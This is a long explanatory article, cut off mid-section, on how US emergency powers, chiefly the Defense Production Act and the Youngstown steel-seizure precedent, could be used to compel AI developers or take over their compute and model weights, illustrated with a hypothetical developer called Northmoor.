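# Emergency powers to compel or take over AI developers

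## What a government could compel an AI developer to do

Emergency powers are legal powers a government holds for wars, disasters and other crises, when ordinary law would be too slow or too weak. In the United States, most of those that apply to private industry belong to the president, under laws Congress passed decades before large AI models existed. Past presidents used them to put military orders ahead of civilian ones and, during the world wars, to take over railways and factories. These powers now affect AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In October 2023 President Biden used one of these laws to require developers to report on their training. In February 2026 the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the current administration calls the Department of War) threatened to use the same law against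 Anthropic in a dispute over how the military may use the company's models.

### What a developer has that a state might want

An AI developer's most valuable asset is probably its model weights, the files of numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without the company's help. Copying the files is quick and leaves the original in place, so a government that took the weights for a month could keep a copy after returning them.

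Model weights can't be used without compute, meaning the chips and data centres on which companies train and run their models. Google owns a great deal of compute. Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of theirs from cloud companies, so a government may have to send an order about the chips they use to a cloud company, which has other customers in the same data centres.

The developer's staff know how to keep the present model running and how to train the next one. A government that obtained a copy of the weights would not get that knowledge with it, and engineers can resign.

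A developer also decides who may use its model, at what price and for what purposes, and it can cut a customer off. It forbids certain uses through contract terms called usage restrictions, and it also trains the model to refuse some requests. Even if a customer gets the contract changed, the model may still refuse.

Finally, the company holds safety information, such as the results of tests for dangerous abilities and records of what went wrong in use. Outsiders mostly know only what the company chooses to publish. This information may be the most useful thing the company holds for a government that is only trying to find out whether it has a problem, and the company loses the least by handing it over.

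### Five degrees of compulsion

An order to hand over a test report and an order to hand over the whole company are both compulsion, but they raise very different legal questions. A scale with five degrees of compulsion helps to distinguish such orders.

Northmoor is a hypothetical AI developer that rents its chips from a cloud company and sells access to a single model. Its contracts forbid customers from using the model to break into computer systems, and it has trained the model to refuse such requests. In this scenario, a foreign power has just hacked part of the electricity grid.

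1. Report information. The Commerce Department orders Northmoor to state within 30 days how much compute its latest training run used, who can get at the weights, and how the model did in tests of hacking ability. Northmoor keeps everything it has and goes on selling as before.
2. Serve the government first. The Pentagon orders time on the model to search the grid's software for flaws. Northmoor is short of compute, so it must fill this order and let a bank wait. The Pentagon gets the same product as the bank, on the same terms.
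3. Supply on the government's terms. The Pentagon now wants to break into the attacker's own networks, which Northmoor's contract forbids. The new order requires Northmoor to supply the same model with that clause struck out.
4. Make something new. Striking out the clause has not helped much, because the model still refuses. The government orders Northmoor to retrain it until it complies. Northmoor's engineers must now build a product that no customer has ever bought and that the company did not want to exist.
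5. Surrender property or control. The government takes a copy of the weights and takes over the data centre lease, or it leaves both in place and installs an official to run the company. If this is for a time, it is a seizure. If the government becomes the lasting owner, it is nationalisation.

Real orders will not always fit a single degree. Developers often put separate filters around a model, and switching one off for a single customer might take an afternoon, whereas retraining the model could take weeks. A company and a government would have reasons to disagree about whether switching off a filter belongs at degree 3 or degree 4. A large enough order at degree 2 can also come close to degree 5. If the Pentagon takes all of Northmoor's compute for a year, the shareholders still own the company, but it has nothing to sell.

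An order's degree depends on what the government obtains, whatever officials call the order. A demand for the weights belongs at degree 5 even if officials describe it as a request for information, because once the government has a working copy, Northmoor can no longer control how the government uses the model.

### The Defense Production Act

The law at the centre of the American debate is the *Defense Production Act of 1950* (the Act), which the U.S. Congress passed in the first months of the Korean War. It began with seven titles, as Neenan and Nicastro (2023), in *The Defense Production Act of 1950*, recount in a history for Congress's own research service. Four of them lapsed in 1953, including Title II, the power to requisition and condemn property. Three are still live:

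- Title I lets the president put government orders first, through rated orders that a company must accept and fill before its others, subject to listed exceptions. It also lets the president make allocations, which decide who may receive or use a material, service or facility, and on what conditions.
- Title III provides money, in the form of loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies, to expand production that the country needs for its defence. It pays companies and does not compel them.
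- Title VII holds the definitions, the power to gather information, the rules for voluntary agreements between competitors, and the sunset clause, which ends most of the Act's powers on a set date unless Congress extends them.

The Act is clearest about the lower end of the five-degree scale. Section 705 covers degree 1, allowing the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", inspect premises and take sworn testimony. Someone with authority must first define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and the government must make sure no agency already has adequate data. Title I deals mainly with degree 2.

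Degrees 3 and 4 are harder. Some of the wording is very broad. The president may require anyone the president finds "capable" of filling an order to accept it, and may allocate services on whatever conditions seem necessary for national defence. But Section 707 suggests a narrower power. It forbids a company to give rated orders worse prices or terms than comparable orders, a rule that fits most easily with a company selling what it already sells, on terms it already offers. Northmoor could point out that it applies the same ban on hacking to every customer.

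Title I also excludes employment contracts. The president could order Northmoor to do a job, but could not use Title I to make its engineers stay. This matters little when the government wants its orders filled first, but it could matter a good deal at degree 4, where the whole order depends on skilled people agreeing to do the work.

For degree 5, the Act has contained no express power of seizure since Title II lapsed. An allocation might achieve part of the same result, since it can determine who uses a data centre without changing who owns it. Congress defined "facilities" to include all types of buildings (with a few exceptions, such as farms and churches) and services relating to their use, so rented compute seems to fit fairly easily. Model weights are less certain to be covered. "Materials" include products and the technical information that goes with them, and the president may designate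 any technology as critical, but the definitions do not mention software or models.

A company that wilfully disobeys a Title I order commits a crime. The maximum fine is $10,000, which is negligible for a large AI developer. Executives would presumably worry more that the same section allows up to a year in prison, and that the president can ask a court to order compliance.

The Act is close to expiring. An amendment in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the expiry date from September 30 to December 11, 2026, as part of a stopgap funding bill. President Trump signed the bill on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). Government funding also runs out on December 11. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) reported on December 3, in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*,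 that the Senate was preparing a single package for another stopgap and the annual defence policy bill. Congress used a defence policy bill for the Act's long renewal in 2018, so the package would be a natural place to renew it again.

A missed renewal deadline might change less than it seems. Neenan and Nicastro count 53 renewals by 2023, many of them short. When the Act lapsed in October 1990, Congress took ten months to revive it and then backdated the renewal. The information power in section 705 would continue for two years after the rest of the Act expired. The deadline gives Congress a regular occasion to rewrite the Act, but renewal appears to be the normal outcome.

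### What counts as an emergency

The usual term, "emergency powers," is slightly misleading. A national emergency is a specific legal condition that a president declares by proclamation under the National Emergencies Act of 1976. The declaration activates only particular powers that Congress has written into other laws, and the president must name the ones in use. The emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Congress can end it sooner, but the president can veto that, so in practice Congress would usually need a two-thirds vote in both houses.

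Some laws grant powers only after the government declares an emergency. One is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which covers foreign transactions and property.

Title I, by contrast, needs no declaration. The president need only deem an order "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", and Congress told the agencies that use Title I to write rules for both emergency and non-emergency conditions. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must also find that the material is scarce and essential, and that the defence need cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption.

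The definition of "national defense" covers energy production, homeland security, space and the protection of critical infrastructure, as well as the armed forces. In the Northmoor example, defending the electricity grid would qualify without any reference to a war.

Under Title III, an emergency declaration has almost the opposite effect, because it removes conditions. To guarantee a loan, a president must normally find, among other things, that the borrower cannot get credit on reasonable terms. That requirement does not apply during a declared emergency.

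A bill now before Congress would limit Title I to declared emergencies, declared natural disasters and public health emergencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). This may not restrain a president much, since presidents declare national emergencies on their own authority, but it would at least force the president to claim publicly that there is an emergency.

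### Two kinds of concentration

The underlying worry is that very capable AI could give whoever controls it far too much power. Control of the most capable AI could rest with a few companies or their leaders (private concentration), or with a president or the president's appointees, without effective checks (executive concentration). Emergency powers might protect the public from private concentration, or they might bring about executive concentration.

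Suppose Northmoor's model becomes far better than any rival's at finding ways into computer systems. The company's unelected chief executive would then decide which banks, hospitals and governments get help with their defences. Congress could pass a new law, or the government could bring an antitrust case, but either might take years. A president could issue an order under Title I within days. The president also answers to courts, Congress and eventually voters in a way that a chief executive does not. On this view, emergency power may be the only public check that works in time.

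The opposing worry is that the same order would give the model to a president who already commands the armed forces and the federal police. It would also take away the company's ability to refuse, which may have been one of the few obstacles to misuse. Courts tend to defer to presidents on national defence, and a later ruling against the order could not ensure that every copy of the weights was deleted.

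There is some reason to think that presidents stretch the Act. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it a "general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention" and faults administrations of both parties. But Grabow's complaint is about subsidies to favoured industries, so it is better evidence that the definition of national defence has expanded than that presidents have abused the power to compel.

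The risk of concentrating power varies greatly with the degree of compulsion. A reporting order gives officials information but leaves the model with the developer, so people who fear corporate power and people who fear presidential power could both accept it, provided that the reports do not include the model's weights. At degree 5, control of the model passes to a new holder, and the risk depends on who can check that holder. Corporate and presidential power can also grow together. If a president used an allocation order to send scarce chips to one friendly developer, that company would pull ahead of its rivals and owe its lead to the president.

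## 1917 to 1953: wartime seizures of industry and the Supreme Court's limit

Seizure, the highest degree on the five-degree scale, was once a fairly familiar tool of American government. Presidents Wilson, Roosevelt and Truman all took over private businesses, usually to keep them running and usually under a law that authorized it. Truman had no such law when he seized the steel mills in 1952, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him that year in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. The ruling is still the natural starting point for arguments about what a president may take without authorization from Congress.

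### Railways and radio, 1917 to 1920

By late 1917 the railways could not keep up with wartime traffic, and war materials were waiting for trains. Wilson proclaimed a federal takeover on December 26 and put Treasury Secretary William McAdoo in charge. McAdoo was also Wilson's son-in-law, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, Woodrow Wilson seizes the nation's railroads*. Congress had granted the power in August 1916, while the country was still at peace, through a clause in an Army funding act that let the president take over transport systems in time of war.

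Railway managers mostly continued to run the railways. McAdoo's administration appointed experienced managers as regional and district directors (Financial History, 2024) and told them to stop working for the interests of their own companies.

In March 1918, three months after the takeover, the U.S. Congress (1918) passed the *Federal Control Act*, which offered each railway up to its average annual operating income over the three years to June 1917. The government kept anything the line earned above that. If a company and the government could not agree, three referees would propose a figure, and either side could then go to the Court of Claims, which heard money claims against the government. In the meantime, the government could pay the company up to 90 percent of the estimated sum. The agreements also had to provide for returning each railway in about the same condition as when the government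 took it over.

Federal control lasted a little over two years, until the government gave the railways back on March 1, 1920. The National Archives' *Records of the United States Railroad Administration* shows that the agency continued until 1939 to wind up its accounts. An encyclopedia entry, *Railroad Administration, U.S*, puts federal spending at $1.12 billion, mostly on improvements and equipment. The shareholders owned the railways throughout, and Congress had set a deadline for the return of control, although people often call this episode nationalisation.

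On April 6, 1917, the day the United States entered the war, Wilson told the Navy to take over the radio stations it needed and allowed it to close the others. His order (U.S. State Department, *Executive Order No. 2585*, 1917) cited a 1912 radio law that allowed such a takeover in war or "public peril", with compensation for the owners. The Navy took over and ran 59 commercial stations, according to a count reproduced by the Naval History and Heritage Command.

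*History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (Howeth, 1963) recounts that the Navy then cited wartime necessity to buy the Federal Telegraph Company's stations, followed by the coastal stations of American Marconi, the British-controlled company that dominated the business. The purchases nearly doubled the Navy's stations, from 58 to 111 (New York Herald, 1918). Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels had asked Congress in 1916, before the country entered the war, to buy all the commercial stations, but a House committee did not approve the bill. In December 1918, after the war ended, Daniels asked the same committee to make the Navy's control permanent.

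Daniels argued on security grounds that Britain would otherwise dominate world radio. The committee was unimpressed, and one congressman accused him of using public money to buy what the committee had refused to buy. The Republicans, who favoured private industry, had just won both houses of Congress, and in January 1919 the committee unanimously shelved the bill. Private owners got their stations back on March 1, 1920, but by then the government owned most of the coastal ones, and it kept them. Daniels had come fairly close to turning temporary control into a lasting monopoly, and an election and a committee vote stopped him without any involvement by the courts.

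### Montgomery Ward, 1944 and 1945

During the Second World War the government seized companies in labour disputes more than four dozen times (Waxman and Weitzman, *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure*, 2020). Most of these companies made war materials, but Montgomery Ward was a retailer with about 600 stores and a mail-order business that supplied a fifth of the manufactured goods American farmers bought. Its chairman, Sewell Avery, refused to renew a union contract at the Chicago warehouse and ignored orders from the National War Labor Board, the federal agency that handled wartime labour disputes. The union went on strike on April 12, 1944, and on April 25 Roosevelt ordered the Commerce Department to take over the company's Chicago operations.

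The legal basis was the War Labor Disputes Act of 1943, also called the Smith-Connally Act. It let the president take possession of any "plant, mine, or facility" equipped to produce things that might be necessary or useful for the war effort. Montgomery Ward's lawyers argued that the company's main business had nothing to do with the war. Attorney General Francis Biddle answered that the company had requested and received tens of thousands of priority ratings for scarce supplies, and had promoted itself as essential to the war. An AI developer that tells the federal government its models are vital to national security could face the same argument.

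Biddle also made the much broader claim that the president's constitutional powers in wartime would justify the seizure even without the statute.

When Avery would not leave his office, soldiers carried him out, and newspapers across the country printed a photograph of it. A Gallup poll found that about 60 percent of Americans thought the seizure was a mistake, and the House set up a committee to investigate. The takeover was not very effective, since Avery could run most of the company by telephone. Commerce Secretary Jesse Jones returned the company on May 9, two weeks after Roosevelt's order, according to the American Heritage Center's *Defiance and Consequences* (2018).

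In December workers at the Detroit stores went on strike, and Roosevelt sent in the Army. In *Statement on the Seizure of Montgomery Ward Co. Properties* (1944), he argued that the strike might spread to nearby war plants and that no company could be allowed to defy the labour board. This time Major General Joseph Byron left Avery at his desk and set up in the office next door. Company officials would not hand over the books, so Byron's officers found them themselves, according to Time's *The Army's Here Again*.

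The Army stayed for nearly ten months, until October 18, 1945, using 140 people to run ten of the company's stores. Time's *Experiment Querulous* reports that the Army put its losses at $1.2 million. Montgomery Ward paid $719,320 of this and kept the other $480,680 as damages for lost goodwill, extra record-keeping and the pay rises the Army had granted. Unlike the railways, the company had no compensation formula, so its owners in effect set their own compensation and deducted it from the bill. Avery let the workers keep their raises but cancelled the union terms at once.

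The seizure also produced no binding precedent. A district court ruled against the government on both the statute and the Constitution. An appeals court reversed, holding that "production" in the 1943 Act included handling and transporting goods. The company appealed to the Supreme Court, but the Army returned the property at 11:59 p.m. on the night before the government filed its response. The Court vacated the appeals ruling and had the case dismissed as moot, without ruling on Biddle's constitutional theory.

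### What Congress granted in 1950 and took back in 1953

The 1943 seizure power ended with the war. Congress considered giving presidents a permanent power to seize plants during strikes when it wrote a new labour law, the Taft-Hartley Act, in 1947, but the House rejected this by more than three to one. Under the new law, a president could ask a court to halt a dangerous strike for up to 80 days. If that failed, the matter went to Congress.

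During the Korean War, Congress gave the president a different kind of power, aimed at supply. Title II of the Defense Production Act let the president requisition materials and property. The act drew on the War Powers Acts of the Second World War, as Neenan and Nicastro explain. In July 1951 Congress added a power to condemn property, which normally goes through a court that settles the price, whereas in a requisition officials take the property by order and the government pays for it. Both powers ended on June 30, 1953, and Congress formally repealed Title II in 2009.

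With that express power gone, anyone who wants to use today's Act to obtain a developer's weights would most likely rely on the Title I power to allocate. The Act's history makes that harder, because the 1950 Act contained both Title I and Title II, and Congress would hardly have needed a separate title for taking if the power to allocate already included it.

This argument has limits, because Congress often writes overlapping powers and an allocation need not transfer ownership. The end of Title II is therefore only weak evidence against a power to order a data centre reserved for military work, but it is strong evidence against a power to order the permanent transfer of model weights. A few seizure statutes outside the Act remain in force.

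### The steel seizure of 1952

In December 1951 the steelworkers' union announced that it would strike when its contracts ran out. Truman referred the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, whose report did not lead to a settlement, and the union called a national strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9, 1952. American troops were fighting in Korea, and nearly every weapon they used contained steel. A few hours before the deadline, Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the country's steel mills.

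Very little changed inside the mills, except that Sawyer, rather than the companies, could now set wages and working conditions. He told the company presidents to stay on as operating managers for the United States. The companies went on collecting their own revenue and could still pay dividends. Sawyer was to return the mills once he judged that the national defence no longer required him to hold them.

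Truman had three statutes to choose from and used none of them:

- The Selective Service Act of 1948 allowed the government to seize a plant that failed to fill a compulsory government order.
- Title II of the Defense Production Act, then still in force, allowed it to condemn property. The government's lawyers called this route "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis.
- The Taft-Hartley Act allowed it to seek a court order delaying the strike.

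The government admitted that it had not met the conditions of the two property statutes. Truman's order relied instead on his general powers under the Constitution and as commander in chief. Waxman and Weitzman found that his lawyers copied most of that argument almost word for word from the Montgomery Ward briefs. Truman did have a statute he could use to seize railways. The Truman Library's *Possession, Control, and Operation of Certain Railroads* shows that he took over railways under the same 1916 act that Wilson had used.

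The steel companies obeyed under protest and sued. A district judge ruled for them on April 30, but an appeals court suspended that ruling the same day, so the government kept the mills. The Supreme Court heard the case on May 12 and 13 and decided it on June 2, 55 days after Truman's order.

Truman lost by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Court, reasoned that the president's authority had to come from either a statute or the Constitution. No statute authorised this seizure, and Congress had rejected seizure as a way of settling strikes in 1947. The president's command of the armed forces did not extend to taking private property at home to keep production going. His general executive power did not justify the seizure either, because Truman had set his own policy instead of carrying out the policies of Congress. Black added that even if earlier presidents had seized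 businesses without permission, that could not take the power away from Congress.

The other five justices in the majority each wrote separately and gave different reasons. Justice William Douglas argued that only Congress can pay for property, so only Congress can authorise taking it. He also warned that although "a kindly President" was using seizure to raise wages, another might use it to hold wages down or curb the unions. Justice Felix Frankfurter noted that Congress had authorised seizures at least 16 times since 1916, always with limits. He left open whether a president could seize property for a short, fixed period that ended automatically unless Congress approved, and a future president might try to use that opening.

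Chief Justice Fred Vinson, who had advised Biddle on the wartime seizures, wrote the dissent. He quoted Biddle's opinion with approval and pointed out that two justices in the majority had taken similar views when they were attorneys general.

### Jackson's three categories

One of those two was Justice Robert Jackson, whose separate opinion sorted presidential actions by what Congress has done about them.

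1. Congress has authorised the action. Here the president's power is at its greatest, because it combines the president's own authority with everything Congress can delegate. Anyone who challenges a seizure of this kind faces a heavy burden. Wilson's takeover of the railways is a good example.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the result is likely to depend on events more than on legal theory. His example was Lincoln's suspension of habeas corpus, the right to have a court review one's detention, during the Civil War. The Constitution does not say who may suspend it. Lincoln went ahead, and Congress ratified the decision in 1863.
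3. The president acts against the express or implied will of Congress. Power is then at its "lowest ebb", and the president can win only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond the control of Congress. Jackson placed the steel seizure here, because Congress had already legislated on how the government could take property and deal with strikes, and Truman had gone around all of it.

Jackson was especially worried by the claim that troops in Korea gave Truman power over industry at home. He thought it "sinister and alarming" that a president could gain control of the domestic economy by sending forces abroad.

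If a president seized model weights today, much of the case would be about which category applied. The government would argue for the first, on the grounds that the power to allocate in Title I covers the weights. The developer would argue for the third, on the grounds that Congress granted a power to take property in 1950, let it end in 1953 and repealed it in 2009, which amounts to a refusal. The government could answer that letting a power lapse does not forbid it, and that Congress did not have model weights in mind on any of those dates. That argument would put the case in the second category.

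A developer would have a weaker case on this point than the steel companies had. Congress considered seizure as a remedy for strikes in 1947 and rejected it, and Truman then used it for that purpose. The end of Title II is a less specific sign of what Congress wanted. Still, a president in the second category would have no statute to rely on and would be asking the courts to approve a power that the Supreme Court refused to find in the Constitution during the Korean War.

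### From steel mills to model weights

The rule in *Youngstown* concerns the source of the president's authority, so it should apply to model weights as much as to steel. The facts carry over less well, though they fit data centres best. A government could take over the data centre that Northmoor rents, keep the technicians on, and later return the building in working order. The owner would temporarily lose the use of it, and someone could put a price on that loss, much as Congress did for the railways.

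The government would probably seize a model's weights for a different reason than Truman seized the steel mills. He wanted the mills to keep making the same steel under the same managers. The closest equivalent would be a government stepping in to keep Northmoor's model online while its engineers were on strike. That could happen, but a government would more likely step in because Northmoor had refused to allow some use of the model, and leaving the managers in charge would then defeat the purpose.

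Getting the property back would also help an AI developer less than it helped the steel companies. When the Court ruled against Truman, the government could give up control of the mills, and the owners would again have everything they had lost. A ruling for Northmoor would not by itself remove the copies of its weights that the government had already made. The first court to rule for the steel companies took 22 days, which would be ample time to copy the weights, so a court order would be most useful before the first copy left the building.

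*Youngstown* helps Northmoor somewhat on this point. The government had argued that the steel companies should wait and sue for money later. The Court disagreed, partly because earlier cases cast doubt on whether owners could recover money for an unlawful taking, and partly because the damage from seizing a working business would be hard to measure. The damage from a copied model would be even harder to measure, which is a good reason for a judge to act early.

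The government avoided a Supreme Court ruling in the Montgomery Ward case by giving the property back. If it had taken a copy of Northmoor's model weights, it could try to avoid a ruling by announcing that it had deleted the copy and asking the court to dismiss the case. Northmoor could reply that the dispute was not over as long as nobody could confirm the deletion, but it is hard to know whether a court would accept that.

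The railway formula would also fail for a company like Northmoor if it spent more on training than it earned. Its average operating income over three years might be negative, even if buyers would pay billions for the weights. The 1918 Act let the president agree a different sum where "undeveloped or abnormal conditions" made past earnings an unfair measure. This exception for the railways would probably be the normal case for a young AI developer. The government would still have a constitutional duty to pay, but there would be much less agreement about the amount.

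The Navy's radio stations may be the closest precedent, because the government kept something after the emergency ended. But a radio station is hard to hide. Congress knew what Daniels had bought and what it had cost, and the committee could question him in public. A copy of an AI model fits on a few storage drives, so a committee might never learn that it existed.

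## 1953 to 2022: how the Defense Production Act works in practice

After the power to requisition lapsed in 1953, Title I was the main way for a president to compel industry under the Act. Officials routinely use its power to issue rated orders, but presidents have very rarely used its power to allocate since the Korean War. James Baker, a law professor and former judge, puts the Pentagon's total at about 300,000 rated orders a year in *A DPA for the 21st Century* (2021). He wrote the paper for CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, to work out how the Act might apply to AI.

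### From the president's finding to a purchase order

Title I requires the president to deem an order necessary or appropriate for national defence. The president cannot personally review 300,000 orders a year, so President Obama delegated the decision in Executive Order 13603 of March 2012. Three departments decide which programmes count as national defence: Defense for military programmes and space, Energy for energy, and Homeland Security for the rest. They approve whole programmes, and any number of orders can then support each one. For example, the approved military programmes include one for military aircraft and one called "Miscellaneous".

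Which department can issue orders depends on what the government wants to buy. The Department of Health and Human Services handles health resources, for example, and Agriculture handles food. Commerce covers everything the executive order does not assign to another department, which includes chips and presumably AI models. Commerce has authorised the Pentagon and a few other agencies to place rated orders themselves. When the Pentagon sends a rated order to an AI developer, it is therefore using authority delegated by Commerce and must follow Commerce's rules.

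A rated order looks much like an ordinary purchase order. Commerce's rules, in the eCFR's *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* (2025), require it to include a rating, a specific delivery date (not "as soon as possible"), a signature and a statement that the order is compulsory. An order rated DO takes priority over all unrated orders. One rated DX, which the defence secretary or deputy secretary must approve, takes priority over DO and unrated orders. Commerce can also issue a directive, which takes priority over both DO and DX orders.

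The rating travels down the supply chain. A company with a DO order for a navigation system must put the same rating on its own order for the semiconductors inside, and the chip maker must do the same with its suppliers. A firm that has never dealt with the Pentagon can therefore receive a compulsory order from another private company.

### Accepting, refusing and disobeying

A company must normally accept every rated order it receives. It has 15 working days to answer a DO order and 10 to answer a DX order. For emergency preparedness, the government can set a deadline as short as six hours if a disaster has struck, or 12 hours if one is imminent.

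Having promised the capacity to ordinary customers is not a valid excuse. If a company cannot meet the delivery date, or could meet it only by disrupting an earlier rated order of equal or higher rank, it must reject that date and offer the earliest one it can manage. Section 700.13 of the rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019), gives five grounds for refusing an order altogether:

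1. The buyer will not or cannot meet the company's regular terms of sale or payment.
2. The company does not supply the item or perform the service.
3. The company makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in two years. If it has sold some, it must accept rated orders up to the amount or share of production that it sold in that time.
4. The buyer makes the item itself. A company cannot use this ground against the federal government.
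5. Accepting would violate another Commerce order or rule under the Act or related laws.

The third ground for refusal might help a developer that keeps its strongest model for internal work. But a company can use any of the five grounds only if it treats its customers alike, and all five apply "unless otherwise directed by Commerce". Commerce could apparently remove a ground by issuing a directive, though the directive could not go further than the Act allows.

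Wilful disobedience can bring heavier penalties than the Act's own, because the same rules also implement a priority power under the Selective Service Act of 1948. The Code of Federal Regulations (2016) lists that law's maximum penalty as a $50,000 fine and three years in prison. If a company breaks the rules by honest mistake, Commerce may first send it a written notice. If the company then does nothing, the violation may be treated as wilful.

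A company can ask Commerce for an exception to an order, for instance because the order causes it exceptional hardship. Commerce has 25 working days to respond, and the company must keep obeying the order unless Commerce grants relief in writing. The company can also go to court, but Baker found surprisingly little litigation over Title I, and most of the leading cases date from the 1950s.

### An example with 10,000 chips

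Suppose the cloud company that serves Northmoor, the hypothetical developer, has 10,000 chips and cannot get more this year. Northmoor rents 5,000 and a bank rents 3,000. The Energy Department has 1,000 under an earlier DO order, and the other 1,000 are idle. The Pentagon then places a DO order for 3,000 chips for 90 days.

The company can use the 1,000 idle chips first. It has to take the other 2,000 from Northmoor and the bank, because the Energy Department's order has the same rank and came earlier. The rules do not specify how to divide a shortage among unrated customers. If the company cuts both by the same proportion, each loses a quarter of its chips.

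Now suppose a DX order arrives for 7,000 chips. Northmoor and the bank lose all their remaining chips, which frees 6,000. The other 1,000 must come from a DO customer. Between orders of equal rank, the one with the earlier delivery date takes precedence, so the chips come from the Pentagon's own DO order and the Energy Department keeps its full allotment.

| Customer | At the start | After the DO order | After the DX order |
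|---|---|---|---|
| New DX order | 0 | 0 | 7,000 |
| Energy Department (DO) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Pentagon (DO) | 0 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Northmoor | 5,000 | 3,750 | 0 |
| Bank | 3,000 | 2,250 | 0 |
| Idle | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

The cloud company gains $4.32 million from the first order. At $2 per chip per hour, renting one chip for 90 days costs $4,320, so the Pentagon pays $12.96 million for its 3,000 chips. The company loses $8.64 million in rent from the 2,000 chips it took from other customers.

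Northmoor and the bank bear the loss. If they can find replacement chips at $3.50 an hour, Northmoor pays an extra $4.05 million over the 90 days and the bank an extra $2.43 million. If they cannot find any, Northmoor might have to delay its next model, which could cost it far more.

Neither of them can expect to recover this money from the cloud company. Section 707 of the Act protects a company from damages for anything that results "directly or indirectly" from complying with an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), a federal appeals court threw out a jury award of about $24.5 million against an aircraft maker that had delivered airliners late during the Vietnam War. The court accepted that both formal orders and informal government pressure to put military work first could excuse the delay.

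Suing the government would probably not work either. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a steel buyer lost a valuable contract because the government had requisitioned the mill's whole output for the First World War. The Supreme Court held that the government owed the buyer nothing, because it had taken the steel and not the contract.

The shield covers only what results from complying with an order, so a cloud company that cut off Northmoor while other chips sat idle could be liable. It might also be liable if it took all 2,000 chips from Northmoor to help an AI developer in which it had invested, though it could argue that the order forced it to choose someone. Baker thinks the shield does not cover torts, such as injuries from a defective product, because Congress did not displace state law clearly enough.

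Some cloud companies, including Google, also train their own models. Commerce's rules apply to deliveries between divisions of the same company, so such a company could not protect its own AI work simply by saying it is internal.

The shield also affects who is likely to challenge an order. The cloud company has the clearest right to do so, but it is making money and faces little risk of having to pay damages. Northmoor has the strongest reason to object, but the order is not addressed to it.

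### The allocation power

A rated order still leaves the government as a customer with a place in the queue. With an allocation, Commerce can control the queue itself. The eCFR's *Allocation Actions* (2026) provides for three types of order:

- A set-aside makes a company reserve capacity for rated orders that have not arrived yet. The cloud company might have to keep 3,000 chips free.
- A directive tells a company to do something or stop doing it. It could forbid the use of certain chips for training new models.
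- An allotment fixes the most that anyone may use for a particular defence purpose.

Commerce's rules make allocation a last resort. The department may allocate only if rated orders cannot meet the government's needs, or if they would cause severe and prolonged disruption to the economy. It must first write a plan that estimates the effect on civilian customers, and must spread the burden fairly among suppliers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014) introduced these procedures after Congress told agencies in 2009 to write them. Since they are regulations, a later administration could loosen them.

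The fairness rule protects chip suppliers but does not govern who receives the chips. The Act provides for small businesses to receive a fair share of any material the president allocates, but no similar provision would stop a president from sending most of the available chips to one large developer and leaving its rivals short.

Section 101(b) also requires the president to make findings of scarcity and hardship before the government controls the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. Under Commerce's procedure, the secretary makes the findings in writing and the president approves them. The requirement applies to rated orders too, if they are large enough to control a market.

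This condition protects AI companies less than it might seem. Taking some of one cloud company's chips would hardly count as controlling general distribution. The condition also mentions only materials, while the allocation power also covers services and facilities. A chip is a material, but renting time on one looks more like a service, so the government could argue that it may control rented compute without first finding it scarce. A cloud company could answer that the Act's definition of materials includes services "ancillary" to their use, and it is unclear who would win.

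Baker called the language of the allocation power "broad, if not breathtaking". He believed the executive had not used it since the Korean War, apart from arrangements for calling up civilian aircraft. He seems to have overlooked an April 2020 order in which the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) allocated certain masks and gloves for domestic use, so that nobody could export them without its approval.

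Commerce has since taken a similar step with scrap. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Restricts Exports of Black Mass, Tungsten Waste and Scrap* (2026) describes an order that reserves all sales of shredded battery material and tungsten scrap for American buyers for a year from August 27, 2026. The order followed President Trump's July 30 finding that the materials were scarce and essential. Sellers can request exceptions, including for hardship.

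The mask and scrap orders are evidence that the power is still in use, but both mainly controlled exports. The owners kept their goods and could sell them to any domestic buyer. Ordering an American company to hand its main asset to the government would go much further.

### How "national defense" widened

Congress wrote the Act with steel and tanks in mind. According to Neenan and Nicastro, it has since gradually expanded the purposes for which a president can use the Act. In 1975 Congress added a separate power to prioritise energy supplies, which the government used during the California energy crisis of 2000 and 2001. Congress added emergency preparedness to the Act's definition of national defence in 1994, critical infrastructure protection in 2003 and homeland security in 2009.

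Critical infrastructure is probably the easiest of these to stretch. The Act defines it as systems, "whether physical or cyber-based", whose loss would debilitate national security, including economic security and public health. By 2011 the government had used rated orders to prepare for hurricanes, respond to the H1N1 flu and support the FBI's Terrorist Screening Center. Presidents have stretched the Act, as the Cato Institute complains, but Congress did much of the stretching itself.

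A wider definition gives the president more reasons to issue an order but does not change what an order can require. A company that could refuse to make an unfamiliar product for the Army can refuse for the same reason when the product is for flood relief.

### COVID-19 and General Motors' ventilators

The pandemic was the biggest public test of Title I in decades, and General Motors was the best-known target. On March 20, 2020, GM announced that it was working with Ventec Life Systems, a small ventilator maker, to increase Ventec's output. A week later the two companies said they would build ventilators at a GM plant in Kokomo, Indiana.

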